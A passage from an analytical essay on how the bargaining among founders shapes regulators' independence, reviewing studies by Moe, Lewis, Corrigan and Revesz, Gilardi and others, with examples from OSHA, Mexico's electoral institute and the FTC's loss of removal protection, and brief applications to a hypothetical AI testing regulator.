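The timing fits Foster and Warren's model, but they built the model to explain this history, so the fit isn't an independent test. Neither group fully controls the agency in their model, but it is far from neutral because it is much closer to the liberals than to the populists.

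Both groups wanted to restrain business, so their bargain favoured independence from the supervised firms. Even so, some farmers' leaders in Illinois opposed a railway commission because they thought the railway companies could easily co-opt it. They preferred a law that set rates directly, which would leave less for the companies to influence.

### Founders who want the regulator to fail

Terry Moe was much more pessimistic about compromise in 1989. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, he argued that the interest groups that win a new agency usually have to bargain over its structure with the groups that opposed it. In his view, those opponents don't want a neutral, effective agency and are "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy".

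Opponents therefore ask for rules that let politicians intervene and appointments that let them direct the agency. They also want the right to present evidence, appeal against decisions and cause delay, and they want the agency to justify its decisions with supposedly objective assessments of the consequences. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast saw some of these procedures as ways for founders to protect the groups they wanted to help, but in Moe's account the agency's opponents demand them as a condition of letting it exist.

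One of his examples is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces workplace safety rules. Trade unions feared that later governments would neglect the agency, so they secured awkward provisions to force it to act. Business groups used the compromise to fragment the system, and the 1970 law gave research to a separate institute and employers' appeals to a separate commission. Each provision made sense to the group that demanded it, but nobody trying to make workplaces safer would have designed the whole system this way.

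Concessions like these can reduce both kinds of independence. Political control over appointments makes the agency more dependent on politicians, while opportunities to appeal and delay mostly help firms that can pay lawyers. Other concessions leave the agency free to decide but unable to do much. Moe thought the choices made at an agency's founding usually matter more than later ones, which suggests that all these concessions tend to last.

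Foster and Warren reject Moe's view that agencies are inefficient, because the agency in their model allows a deal that both founding groups prefer to no deal. But both groups want to regulate business. Their main model leaves out big business, the obvious opponent, so nobody in it has a reason to ask for a weak agency.

Whether compromise strengthens or weakens a regulator depends on what the founders disagree about. Two parties that both want AI models tested, but distrust each other's appointees, have a reason to choose a neutral tester. But if one party wants no testing and can extract concessions without being able to block the law, it has a reason to demand a weak tester. A negotiation can include both disputes, and could then produce a regulator whose head is very hard to dismiss but has hardly any power.

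### Dividing the seats

Founders who distrust each other can also divide the board. Suppose two parties each appoint three of a regulator's six members, and decisions need four votes. Neither party can use the regulator against the other, but each can block any decision.

The effect depends on what happens when the board doesn't act. Suppose one party's members want AI testing at 30, the other's want it at 70, and companies currently test at 35. A proposal for 50 fails because the first party's members prefer 35. Current practice then continues by default, so deadlock suits companies that are content with it. If companies were testing at only 5, the first party's members would accept any increase to below 55, and the board could agree on a large one.

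Even without deadlock, members may act mainly as watchdogs for the parties that appointed them, reporting back on the regulator's work and objecting when the other party seems to benefit. This might expose favouritism that a board of like-minded experts would miss. But it makes each member less independent of politicians, even if neither party controls the board.

### Founders who agree with each other too much

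Founders may also have too little reason to distrust one another. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* criticises theories that explain political institutions mainly by the benefits of cooperation. A winning coalition in a democracy can use public authority to set up an agency that favours its members, and the losers have to accept it unless they leave the country, whereas people who expect to lose from a market arrangement can usually walk away. Agreement among the founders is therefore good evidence that they benefit, but not that anyone else does.

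Moe doubts that the losers will often pay the winners to choose something better, as an economist might suggest. Somebody would have to identify everyone affected, agree on the payments and make the deal last through changes of government, which will usually be too difficult.

The three companies at 10, 15 and 20 have this kind of common interest. They may compete fiercely for customers, but they all prefer testing at 15 to testing at 60. The members of the public who want 60 could hardly organise a payment to change the companies' minds.

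A voluntary body founded by companies can't impose its rules as a legislature can, so a rival developer that dislikes the rules may be able to stay out. The rival loses that option if governments or large customers start to require membership. People with no connection to the body may also bear the risks of a badly tested model, and a developer's freedom to stay out does little to protect them.

### When founders may not need an independent body

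Founders who can block each other may have less reason to create an independent regulator. If one party wants a testing level of 30 and the other wants 70, and they write 50 into a statute, neither can change it later without the other's agreement. The statute may protect the policy from change as well as an independent regulator would.

Gilardi sets out two opposed predictions about how veto players affect agency independence. Researchers who study central banks tend to see veto players as a precondition for delegation, because giving a bank independence reassures nobody if the next government can easily take it back. Countries with more veto players should therefore have more independent agencies. Researchers who study regulation tend to see veto players as a substitute for delegation, because an independent agency adds less where policy is already hard to change. In that case, agencies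 should be less independent in countries with more veto players.

He also reports Mark Hallerberg's argument that each player gives up less control by delegating when there are many veto players, because no single player had a decisive influence on policy to begin with.

These are predictions about formal independence. Gilardi points out that Tsebelis expects veto players to affect only an agency's independence in practice, and takes no position on how they affect its design. Both the substitution argument and Tsebelis's could therefore be right. Founders who can block each other might write few protections into the rules, and the agency might still have a lot of freedom because they can't agree to overrule it. Gilardi's index would then understate how independent the agency was in practice.

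The outcome also depends on whether policymakers can rely on each other to keep a deal. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, treat regulation as a deal among policymakers that has to hold over time. If a country's institutions can protect such deals, policymakers can adopt flexible regulation. Otherwise they tend to write rigid rules, which are harder for one side to exploit later, or to keep the industry in public ownership.

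One of Spiller and Tommasi's cases is the water company Azurix, which paid almost $440 million in 1999 to run a large concession in Argentina's Buenos Aires Province. Azurix decided to give up the concession after about two years, claiming that the provincial government had broken written commitments, including one on adjusting prices. Spiller and Tommasi think some governments can attract investors only with exclusive licences and precise guarantees on returns. A regulator bound by such guarantees has little control over prices, however well the law protects its head.

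A fixed rule is a poor substitute for a regulator when the technology changes quickly. If the parties at 30 and 70 write a specific test into an AI law, they have to negotiate again when developers build something the test doesn't cover. A regulator with the power to update the test would spare them this. Veto players should therefore be a weaker substitute for delegation in AI than in a field where a good rule lasts for decades.

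Adding a veto player also has no clear effect in Foster and Warren's model. A president who could block radical laws might reassure the liberals enough that they would no longer need an agency. But the president could also block the moderate regulation the liberals wanted, which would make a coalition with the populists more valuable to them.

### Predictions to test

The theories disagree about which formal rules will protect a regulator from politicians. If mutual distrust matters most, bodies negotiated by several founders should have more joint appointments and stronger protection from removal than bodies with one founder. If veto players substitute for delegation, regulators should have less formal independence in countries where policy is hard to change. Moe's argument implies that where a regulator's opponents helped write its rules, there will be more political control over appointments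 and more opportunities for intervention.

Predictions about independence in practice are easier to separate from the effects of the founding documents. A regulator should decide against individual politicians more often when the people who must agree to overrule it want very different things. It should lose some of that freedom when one party wins every office whose consent is needed to overrule it, even if its rules stay the same. A board divided equally between parties should be harder for either party to control but should also deadlock more often.

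A body's independence from the firms it supervises probably depends little on the number of founders and much more on whether at least one of them wanted stricter oversight than the firms did and could refuse to weaken it. If firms or their political allies bargained over a public regulator, its procedures are likely to give companies more chances to appeal and delay. A body founded only by companies is likely to discipline one of them sometimes for breaking a shared rule, but rarely to act against a practice from which they all profit.

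## Are agencies founded by negotiation more independent on paper?

American agencies created by legislation tend to have more protection from the president than agencies a president created alone. In Western Europe, however, regulators tend to have less protection in countries where more actors must agree before policy can change. For both regions, researchers measured formal independence from elected politicians, but not independence from the firms an agency supervises.

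### Agencies that a president creates alone

*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) makes the most direct comparison, using 425 US agencies created between 1946 and 1995. It compares agencies created by executive action, which is close to founding by a single actor, with agencies created by legislation, which usually has to be negotiated. The agencies created by executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control.

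Researchers measure this insulation by looking at a few design features. In *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, Lewis describes the five he used in a 2003 book on the same subject. One is the agency's location, because an agency outside the president's own office and the cabinet departments is harder to direct. Others include whether several members run the agency together and whether they serve fixed terms. A president can immediately replace a single head who has no protection from removal. If five members serve staggered terms and one leaves each year, a president who waits for vacancies needs between two and three years to appoint a majority.

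Part of the difference between the two kinds of agency is unsurprising, because the next president can revoke any protection that an order grants.

Congress also has some choice about which agencies get a statute. According to Lewis, Congress usually gives a new task to the executive branch and lets the president or a department head set up a unit to carry it out. The department then mentions the unit in its budget request, and the unit can operate once Congress provides the money. If Congress is content for the president to control an agency, it often has no reason to write the agency into law.

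A statute allows Congress to insulate an agency. But if Congress tends to write statutes for agencies it has already decided to insulate, the founding process could look more powerful than it is. Suppose Congress wants 100 new agencies, 30 of them insulated. It writes statutes for those 30 and 10 others, and leaves the president to create the remaining 60. A researcher would find that 75 per cent of the statutory agencies were insulated and none of the president's were. But if Congress had written statutes for all 100, it would still have insulated only 30.

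The comparison between orders and laws therefore suggests that a president acting alone rarely creates a well-insulated agency. It is weaker evidence on whether hard bargaining produces more insulation than easy agreement, since a law can pass with little negotiation when one party controls the presidency and both houses.

### The dispute over divided government

A better way to test the effect of bargaining is to compare agencies created under unified and divided government. Government is divided when a party other than the president's controls the House, the Senate or both, so rival parties must agree to pass a law.

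Lewis's 2003 book is the main source for the claim that divided government leads to more insulation, but his argument was conditional. He expected members of Congress to want more insulation when they disagree with the president, and to consider who is likely to be president later. They can act on these wishes only if they can agree among themselves. Lewis tested this on agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using divided government to measure disagreement, the president's approval rating to measure how long the president was likely to stay in office, and the size of the House majority to measure Congress's ability to act.

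In such a model, the effect of divided government depends on the size of the majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that divided government changes the chance of insulation by 3 × (m − 60) percentage points, where m is the majority's percentage of House seats. Divided government then lowers the chance by 15 points if the majority has 55 per cent of the seats, perhaps because a narrow opposition majority can't hold together against the president, and raises it by 15 points if the majority has 65 per cent.

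Corrigan and Revesz (2017), in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, complained that legal scholars had turned this into a simple rule that divided government produces independent agencies. They also argued that Lewis's own results pointed the other way in almost all plausible cases. To test the rule again, they collected data on 68 agencies created by statute between 1887 and 2015, all with the power to make rules, decide cases and enforce the law. They recorded removal protection directly, because American lawyers treat it as the main mark of an independent agency.

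When the president's opponents controlled the Senate, a larger majority made Congress more likely to create an agency with some features of independence. Changes in the House had no comparable effect. Corrigan and Revesz suggest that the Senate mattered more because a minority of senators can block a bill by filibuster and because the Senate confirms the president's nominees.

The article's abstract states that, for a Senate majority of a given size, independence is more likely when the majority belongs to the president's party. But their summary of the article in The Regulatory Review, *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies*, states that it is less likely. Lewis reads their results the same way as the summary, so the abstract probably contains a mistake. If so, their data partly support the claim they set out to challenge.

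Corrigan and Revesz also found that Congress is less likely to grant removal protection when the president is popular, possibly because a popular president can bargain harder. But under Lewis's theory, an opposition Congress has more reason to insulate an agency when the president looks likely to stay in office. The president's popularity may therefore make such a Congress want protection more while making it harder to obtain.

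Lewis accepted several of the criticisms. He agreed that he was wrong to treat fixed terms as removal protection. The law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives commissioners fixed terms but doesn't explicitly protect them from removal. But he thinks Congress usually meant a fixed term to imply such protection. He also agreed that researchers should record which party controls each house. In late 2001 and 2002, for example, Republicans held the presidency and the House while Democrats held the Senate, so a large House majority would have helped the president.

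However, he objected to the new sample. Corrigan and Revesz started from agencies that existed in 2015, so they missed those that Congress or a president had already abolished, and poorly insulated agencies are easier to abolish. They also left out agencies created by executive action and most units inside larger departments, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Forest Service. Of the 68 agencies that remained, 53 had some insulation.

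A sample like this can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose unified government produced 100 agencies, of which 20 were insulated, and divided government produced another 100, of which 40 were insulated. The true difference is 20 percentage points. If a researcher misses 95 per cent of the agencies without insulation, 24 agencies remain from unified government and 43 from divided government. The insulated shares become 83 and 93 per cent, which halves the difference to 10 points.

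A statistical model that compares odds would still give the right answer if the researcher missed agencies at random. In the example, the odds that an agency is insulated are 2.67 times higher under divided government both before and after the exclusions. But with only seven uninsulated agencies left, the estimate would be very imprecise. A narrower sample is also defensible, since the Forest Service is a poor guide to how Congress designs regulators.

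Lewis also questioned the dates in the new data, which list the Department of Labor as created in 1977, although a department responsible for labour existed by 1903. A wrong date can match an agency's design to the wrong president and Congress. His objection to the date for the Social Security Administration is less convincing. Corrigan and Revesz use 1995, when it left a larger department, whereas Lewis dates it to the 1930s. For a study of independence, the year an agency became separate may be more useful.

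Both sides misread some of the statistics, or at least read them too favourably. Corrigan and Revesz stressed that divided government was statistically significant in only one of thirteen estimates, and then only at the 10 per cent level. Lewis replied that the coefficient means little on its own when the effect depends on the size of the majority. In the invented formula above, the coefficient alone gives an effect of minus 180 percentage points, but this applies only to a majority with no seats, which cannot exist.

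But Lewis's results are weaker than his conclusion that they "largely confirm" the earlier claim. When he re-estimated his models, divided government increased insulation only when the House majority exceeded a threshold somewhere between 57 and 63 per cent of seats. Only about 20 per cent of the cases in his data had majorities that large, so Corrigan and Revesz were right that the estimates don't show an increase in insulation in most cases. For four of his five measures of insulation, he also couldn't rule out that divided government had no effect.

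He found a similar threshold in the Senate, at about 60 or 61 per cent, and noted that this is roughly the majority needed to end a filibuster. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because his data cover 1946 to 1997 and the Senate required a two-thirds vote until 1975.

These thresholds don't fit well with the idea that negotiation produces independence. Insulation seems to become more likely when an opposition Congress is strong enough to get what it wants from the president. More rivals had to agree when different parties controlled the two houses, but divided government in those years raised insulation in some of Lewis's models and lowered it in others. This evidence is very thin, because Congress created only eight agencies by statute in that period, 1981 to 1986. Still, it doesn't support the view that adding founders who disagree reliably increases insulation.

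The political effects may be large even though they explain few individual cases. According to Lewis, the estimates by Corrigan and Revesz imply that raising an opposition Senate majority from 50 to 60 per cent increases the chance of a given insulating feature by 25 to 36 percentage points. That would roughly double the starting chance of about 33 per cent. Corrigan and Revesz emphasise that their models explain little of the variation between agencies, and recommend detailed case studies to find out what else matters. Their example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose unusual budgetary independence Elizabeth Warren had advocated before she became a senator. Lewis doubts that studying fewer agencies would explain more of the variation, but accepts that case studies can show how a decision came about.

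### Regulators in Western Europe

European data allow a different test, because the number of actors who can block a policy change (veto players) varies much more across countries than it does over time in the United States. Gilardi used his data on 106 regulators in seventeen countries and seven sectors to test whether veto players are a precondition for formal independence or a substitute for it.

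Regulators in countries with more veto players had less formal independence, which favours the substitution argument. Gilardi estimated the following relationship, which uses a standard regression:

Index = 0.047 + 0.324U + 0.220F + 1.489R − 1.899R² − 0.063V

U is 1 for telecoms and electricity regulators and 0 for others. F is 1 for financial and competition regulators. U and F are both 0 for pharmaceutical, food safety and environmental regulators. R is replacement risk, which is higher when governments are short-lived and when parties with different aims take turns in office. V measures veto players and ranges from about −1.5 in the country with the fewest to 1.8 in the country with the most.

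The table applies the formula to regulators in countries with an average replacement risk of 0.254.

| | Telecoms or electricity | Pharmaceuticals, food or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest veto players | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Most veto players | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Going from the fewest veto players to the most lowers the predicted score by 0.20, a substantial difference given the average score of 0.41. The sector matters more. Under the same political conditions, telecoms and electricity regulators score 0.32 higher than health, safety and environmental regulators, as one would expect if governments protect regulators mainly to reassure investors.

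The result for veto players counts against the simple claim that more founders mean more independence. German and Swiss regulators scored much lower on average than those in Britain, Ireland, France and Sweden. Yet Britain is usually governed by a single party, which could have kept control of its regulators more easily than a German coalition could.

This result is not entirely robust, though. Gilardi averaged three existing measures of veto players, which don't agree closely with one another. Two of them produced a clear negative relationship when used separately. The third, from a World Bank database, also produced a negative estimate, but it could easily be due to chance. The study has 106 regulators, but all the regulators in a country share the same score for veto players, so the comparison effectively depends on seventeen countries.

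Another problem is that 23 of the 106 regulators were ministries, which scored zero. Gilardi ran another model that separated the decision to create an independent regulator from the decision about how much to protect it. Countries with more veto players were less likely to have a separate regulator. Among the 83 separate regulators, the number of veto players had no clear relationship with the strength of the rules. He warns that this model may be unreliable because nearly the same variables explain both decisions. But if it is right, veto players mostly affect whether a country creates a separate regulator and have little to do with how well the rules protect it.

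Gilardi's results on changes of government support part of the political uncertainty theory. For a telecoms regulator in a country with an average number of veto players, the formula predicts an independence score of 0.42 when the government's risk of being replaced is lowest. The predicted score rises to 0.66 at a risk of about 0.39, then falls slightly to 0.60 at the highest risk. Governments apparently protect regulators more when they fear a rival will take over, but less so if they expect to return to office quickly.

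The rise is better established than the fall. When Gilardi tried three veto-player measures separately in the standard regression, the fall was statistically significant with only one. The measure of replacement risk is also crude. It rightly gives a low score to Italy in the late 1970s, when governments changed often but the parties in them didn't. But it is an average over 1960 to 2000, so a government that created a regulator in 1990 may have felt much safer, or much more threatened, than it suggests.

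A companion study partly addresses this problem. Gilardi followed 119 regulators in the same countries and sectors from about 1950 to 2002 and measured political conditions year by year. Governments that faced more constraints were again less likely to create independent regulators. This is stronger evidence about conditions at founding, but the study does not examine which protections the regulators received.

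### Why central banks look different

Studies of central banks generally find the opposite, that power-sharing leads to more independence. *A Political Explanation of Variations in Central Bank Independence* (Bernhard, 1998) starts its explanation with the finance minister, who has more information about monetary policy than the government's other supporters. They may suspect the minister of using it against them, and an independent bank reduces this worry.

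Bernhard expects politicians to choose an independent central bank under two conditions. Ministers, their party's legislators and their coalition partners must want different things from monetary policy, and ministers must fear losing the votes of those legislators and partners. He tested the argument by comparing central banks across industrial democracies, and examined decisions in Germany, Britain and Italy. In *Banking on Reform*, he later applied similar reasoning to conflicts inside a single party. Politicians adopted an independent bank where such conflicts threatened the party's hold on office.

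This is close to the bargaining argument for independent regulators, but it concerns partners who distrust each other and still want to govern together. The bank helps them avoid a fight that could bring down the government. Counting parties can therefore mislead, because a single party with bitter internal divisions may have more reason to create an independent body than a coalition whose members agree.

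Hallerberg (2002), in *Veto Players and the Choice of Monetary Institutions*, reaches a similar conclusion about coalitions. In unitary states, one-party governments prefer a central bank they can control, while coalition governments prefer one that is politically independent, partly because each party cares more about keeping control over spending, which it can use to benefit its own voters. In federal states, regional governments oppose a dependent bank because it would give the central government more power.

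In a footnote on Hallerberg's work, Gilardi describes central bank independence as "negatively correlated with veto players". But in his own summary, Hallerberg argues that both of his types of veto player, coalition partners and regional governments, lead to more independence.

Even so, the bank that coalitions prefer is only partly independent. Hallerberg argues that they want a politically independent bank that also finances government debt. Ministers can't simply tell such a bank what to do, but its obligation to lend still ties it to them. A regulator's founders could make a similar bargain, protecting its head from dismissal while keeping some control over something they value more, such as its budget.

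Two papers by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage often appear alongside these studies, but neither implies that governments with many veto players write stronger protections. *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* (2002) argues that an independent central bank should be effective only when there are several veto players. *The limits of delegation* (2003) examines when veto players make a government's promises more believable.

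Gilardi (2007) later compared the formal independence of central banks and regulators in Western Europe and called the difference between them an empirical puzzle. One possible explanation is that a coalition can divide up regulation but not monetary policy. If one party runs the energy ministry and another the health ministry, each can keep control of its own regulators. But there is only one interest rate, so the party without the finance ministry would have no control over it and may prefer an independent central bank. If this is right, negotiation leads to independence mainly when founders can't split the powers between them.

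Outside pressure may also distort comparisons between countries. *Transforming Sympathetic Interlocutors into Veto Players* (2021) examines loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to as many as 124 countries between 1980 and 2012. The IMF tended to attach conditions about central bank independence to loans for countries with fewer checks and balances. If those countries then strengthened their rules on central bank independence, a study with a worldwide sample would underestimate any link between veto players and independence. This matters less for studies of rich democracies, most of which rarely borrowed from the IMF in those years.

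### When officials help to write the rules

Most of these studies treat politicians as the only people who shape an agency. In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Tana Johnson examined international organisations, whose legal founders are governments. She found that when staff from existing international organisations helped design a new one, governments had weaker means of controlling it.

These officials had no legal power to block the new body, so they were not founders in the sense used here. They had the expertise and time to work on the details, and a professional interest in bodies that governments couldn't easily direct. Governments negotiating among themselves might each want to keep a veto or control over funding, while an official drafting the rules has more reason to look for ways around those controls.

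Johnson's finding concerns independence from the member governments. Governments may also invite officials to help mainly when they care less about control, which could explain the result. But the finding suggests that a negotiation's effect depends on whether any participant wants the body to be independent for its own sake. Twenty governments that all want to control a new organisation may make it less independent than would five that leave the drafting to experienced staff.

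### What country comparisons can't show

The number of veto players in a country does not determine whether a regulator there was founded by negotiation. The US has many veto players, yet the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute without asking Congress. A country-level study would give the institute the same veto-player score as an agency that Congress had spent years negotiating. In a country with few veto players, a government may still bargain at length with an opposition party, regional leaders or an industry before creating a regulator.

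Gilardi's negative result therefore can't show that negotiating over a regulator weakens it. Perhaps governments in countries with many veto players often avoid negotiation by leaving regulation to a ministry. The few regulators they do negotiate over could be very well protected even if the country's average is low. Testing this would require a record of how each regulator was created, including whose consent it needed and who threatened to refuse.

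Even with such a record, it would be hard to separate the effect of bargaining from the effect of disagreement. Founders bargain hardest when they already want different things, and those who distrust each other may want an independent body whatever procedure they use. The following table separates the two effects for the American case.

| | President and Congress agree | President and Congress disagree |
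|---|---|---|
| The president acts alone | An order creates an agency that Congress also wants | An order creates an agency against Congress's wishes |
| Both must consent | The president's party passes a law | The president and an opposition Congress agree on a law |

If the need for consent protects agencies, those in the bottom row should be more insulated than those above them. If disagreement protects them instead, those on the right should be more insulated than those beside them on the left.

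Howell and Lewis compared the rows, but each row mixes cases of agreement and disagreement. Lewis's later models include a version with only statutory agencies, which compares the two cells in the bottom row. All of those agencies needed a law, so the legal need for consent cannot explain any difference between the cells. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that agencies are more insulated when the president faces a large opposition majority. Disagreement, combined with the strength to act on it, may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of negotiation.

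A cleaner study would keep the disagreement the same and change only who has to consent. Close elections come close to this. A party that wins a majority by one seat can write a regulator's rules alone, while a party that falls one seat short has to negotiate, though the parties and their voters may be much the same in both cases. But governments create few regulators, and only some of those follow a close election.

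A legislature designing an AI regulator can change who has to approve the regulator's rules much more easily than it can change what the approvers want. Requiring two parties to appoint the head jointly might protect the regulator if the parties distrust each other's candidates. But if both want the same compliant head, the requirement will raise the regulator's score for formal independence without making that appointment any harder.

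## Does the independence agreed at the founding last?

Founders write an agency's protections, but they can't control how later politicians will treat those protections. A president may ignore a rule against dismissals, and commissioners who can't be dismissed may still vote as their party wishes. A court may decide that the rule was never valid. Most research on these problems concerns independence from elected politicians, and much less examines whether protections help an agency resist the firms it supervises.

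### Rules and behaviour in Europe

Martino Maggetti found in a 2007 article that strong rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how far each case belongs to a group. For example, a regulator might score 0.8 for formal protection and 0.3 for independence in practice. If strong rules were sufficient, every regulator would score at least as high for practice as for rules, and if they were necessary, none would score higher for practice than for rules. Neither was true of the sixteen European regulators he studied.

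These are demanding tests, because rules can help a great deal without being necessary or sufficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 regulators have strong rules, and that 35 of them are independent in practice, compared with 15 of the other 50. Some regulators are independent without strong rules and some with strong rules are not, but strong rules still more than double the chance of independence. In a sample of sixteen, the same rates would give about six independent regulators out of eight with strong rules and two out of eight without. That difference could easily arise by chance, so Maggetti's sample is too small to show how much the rules help.

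Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, who had earlier surveyed the formal independence of 175 regulators worldwide, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They found that regulators with more legal independence tended to have more independence in practice. They judged independence in practice by the turnover of agency heads, which researchers had already used as a sign of political interference in central banks. Turnover is easier to count than influence, but it misses heads who keep their jobs by giving in, so a regulator with an obedient head could look more independent than one whose head lost the post for defying a minister.

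Formal rules may matter most in political systems with several veto players. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, regulators with high independence from politicians tended either to be older or to combine strong formal protection with such a system. The result for veto players fits Tsebelis's prediction, but the one for age is harder to interpret. Older regulators may have had time to build a reputation, but governments may also have abolished the weaker ones. Either way, a new AI regulator can't rely on age for its independence.

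### How presidents gain control of commissions

Most independent agencies in the United States are commissions, whose members usually serve staggered terms. Many commissions also have limits on removing members and on how many members may belong to the same party.

Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, tested whether these features work. They compared independent agencies with ordinary executive ones by surveying 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives, in 2014 under Barack Obama and in 2020 under Donald Trump. The independent agencies were no more expert than the executive ones and had less influence. They were not particularly insulated from politicians, and their policies were not especially stable. The results were similar under both presidents, although the two governed very differently.

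The independence agreed at the founding may not last, partly because a president can often take over a commission without dismissing anyone. Suppose a commission has five members, at most three of whom may belong to one party, and the outgoing president's party holds three seats. The party limit protects the minority's two seats, so the new president starts with two allies, makes one of them chair, and needs only one vacancy to appoint a majority. If the old chair resigns, as is customary on some commissions, that vacancy comes within weeks.

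Much of a president's influence over a commission then depends on party loyalty. In an earlier article, *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008), the same two scholars argued that growing party polarisation made commissioners more loyal to their own side. A president therefore gets little help from the opposition's commissioners, but can usually rely on those from the president's own party once they form a majority. The later article reports that commissions change policy when the president's party gains a majority. It also describes how the opposition tries to pair the president's loyalists with critics of the president from its own side.

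Presidents and senators can also stop a commission from working by leaving its seats empty. Senate Republicans refused to confirm Obama's nominees to the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, and Devins and Lewis say this effectively neutered the board. Presidents and Congress may also neglect smaller agencies without intending to. When the Supreme Court approved removal protection for commissions in 1935, the federal government had 123 agencies, 30 of them independent. By 2021 it had 423, 47 of them independent, and presidents and Congress had little time for the less prominent ones.

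Devins and Lewis conclude that Congress should stop using this design for new programmes. They would move the smaller independent agencies into the executive branch but keep the design for the major ones, because moving those could have unintended consequences.

The surveys are large, but comparing agencies can't show how independent the protected ones would have been without their protections. Congress may give the strongest protection to the agencies that presidents most want to control. If so, protected and unprotected agencies could end up about equally independent even though the protection helps. The surveys also measure what officials perceive, and officials may not notice influence exerted through the choice of commissioners.

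### Rival loyalties in Mexico

An agency may make balanced decisions even if none of its members is neutral. Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute ran national elections in a country where the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had held power for decades and opponents often accused it of fraud. A 1996 reform transferred control of the institute from the government to nine voting councillors. The lower house of Congress elected them by a two-thirds majority, which no party had on its own. The parties negotiated a list, and each sponsored some of the candidates.

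The councillors were supposed to be non-partisan experts. In *Partisanship in Non-Partisan Electoral Agencies and Democratic Compliance* (2008), Federico Estévez, Eric Magar and Guillermo Rosas estimated each councillor's position from who voted with whom between 1996 and 2006. They found that councillors tended to act as watchdogs for the parties that had sponsored them. Yet the institute had a strong reputation for running clean elections, including the one in 2000 in which the PRI lost the presidency.

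In a hypothetical council, parties A, B and C each sponsor three of the nine councillors, and a decision needs five votes. If someone complains that party A broke the spending limit, A's three councillors will vote to reject the complaint whatever the evidence, but the other six can uphold it. The same applies to complaints against B or C, so no party can block one with its own votes alone. Each party's councillors can also inspect the council's work and report anything that looks wrong.

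Under this arrangement, B and C could still join forces to punish A unfairly, but the possibility of needing A's votes in a later case discourages them. The council is independent of each party but much less so of all three together, because the councillors would have little reason to resist something that benefits every party, such as generous public funding for campaigns.

Now suppose A holds five of the council's seats and B holds the other four. They could excuse each other's offences and punish C for the same ones. Even if they judged every case honestly, C's supporters would have nobody on the council they trusted to confirm it.

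Something similar happened in Mexico in 2003, when the PRI and the conservative National Action Party (PAN) agreed on a new council without the main left-wing party, the Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD). Three years later the PRD's candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost the presidential election by less than one percentage point and refused to accept the result. Estévez and colleagues argue that the partisan make-up of the council helps to explain why the institute failed to get the result accepted. The PRD's exclusion left the institute without councillors whom the losing side had reason to trust, although López Obrador might have disputed such a narrow defeat anyway.

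The councillors' protection lasted only until 2007, when the parties changed the bargain again and agreed to a constitutional reform that let Congress replace councillors before their terms ended.

### How the Federal Trade Commission lost its protection

A regulator can sometimes lose its founding protections without the founders' agreement. The 1914 statute that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, protected its commissioners from being removed without cause. The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

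The 1914 law that created the FTC needed the consent of the House, the Senate and President Woodrow Wilson. It gave the agency five commissioners with seven-year terms and allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to a history of the commissions that the dissenting justices quote, nobody had proposed creating the FTC without making it independent.

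The protection first came under serious attack in the 1930s. William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, had joined the commission in 1925. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *Slaughter* cites a history that describes his close connections with the timber industry, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Humphrey publicly called the agency "an instrument of oppression". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him without giving a legal cause, and after Humphrey died his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. That ruling secured independence from presidents for ninety years, though Humphrey's own independence from industry was doubtful.

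When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic and two Republican commissioners. He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later. This left two members from each party and a vacancy Trump could fill with Senate confirmation. In March he dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the three legal causes and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Filling the vacancy could already have given Republicans a majority, so the main effect of the dismissals was to remove the opposition.

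Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement based on the 1935 precedent. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case itself.

### What the Supreme Court decided

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president. The FTC exercises it by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing companies in federal court. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

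The decision applies directly only to the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections, whose legal basis is now weak. On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' removal protection because of the central bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* says the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

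| Body or official | Removal protection after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Unconstitutional |
| Other commissions that make binding rules, decide cases or sue | Probably unconstitutional, but not yet decided |
| Federal Reserve governors | Upheld |
| Specialised courts such as the Tax Court | Left open |
| Bodies without executive power, such as those that only assist Congress | Possibly allowed |
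| Lower-ranking officers appointed by the head of an agency | Not addressed |

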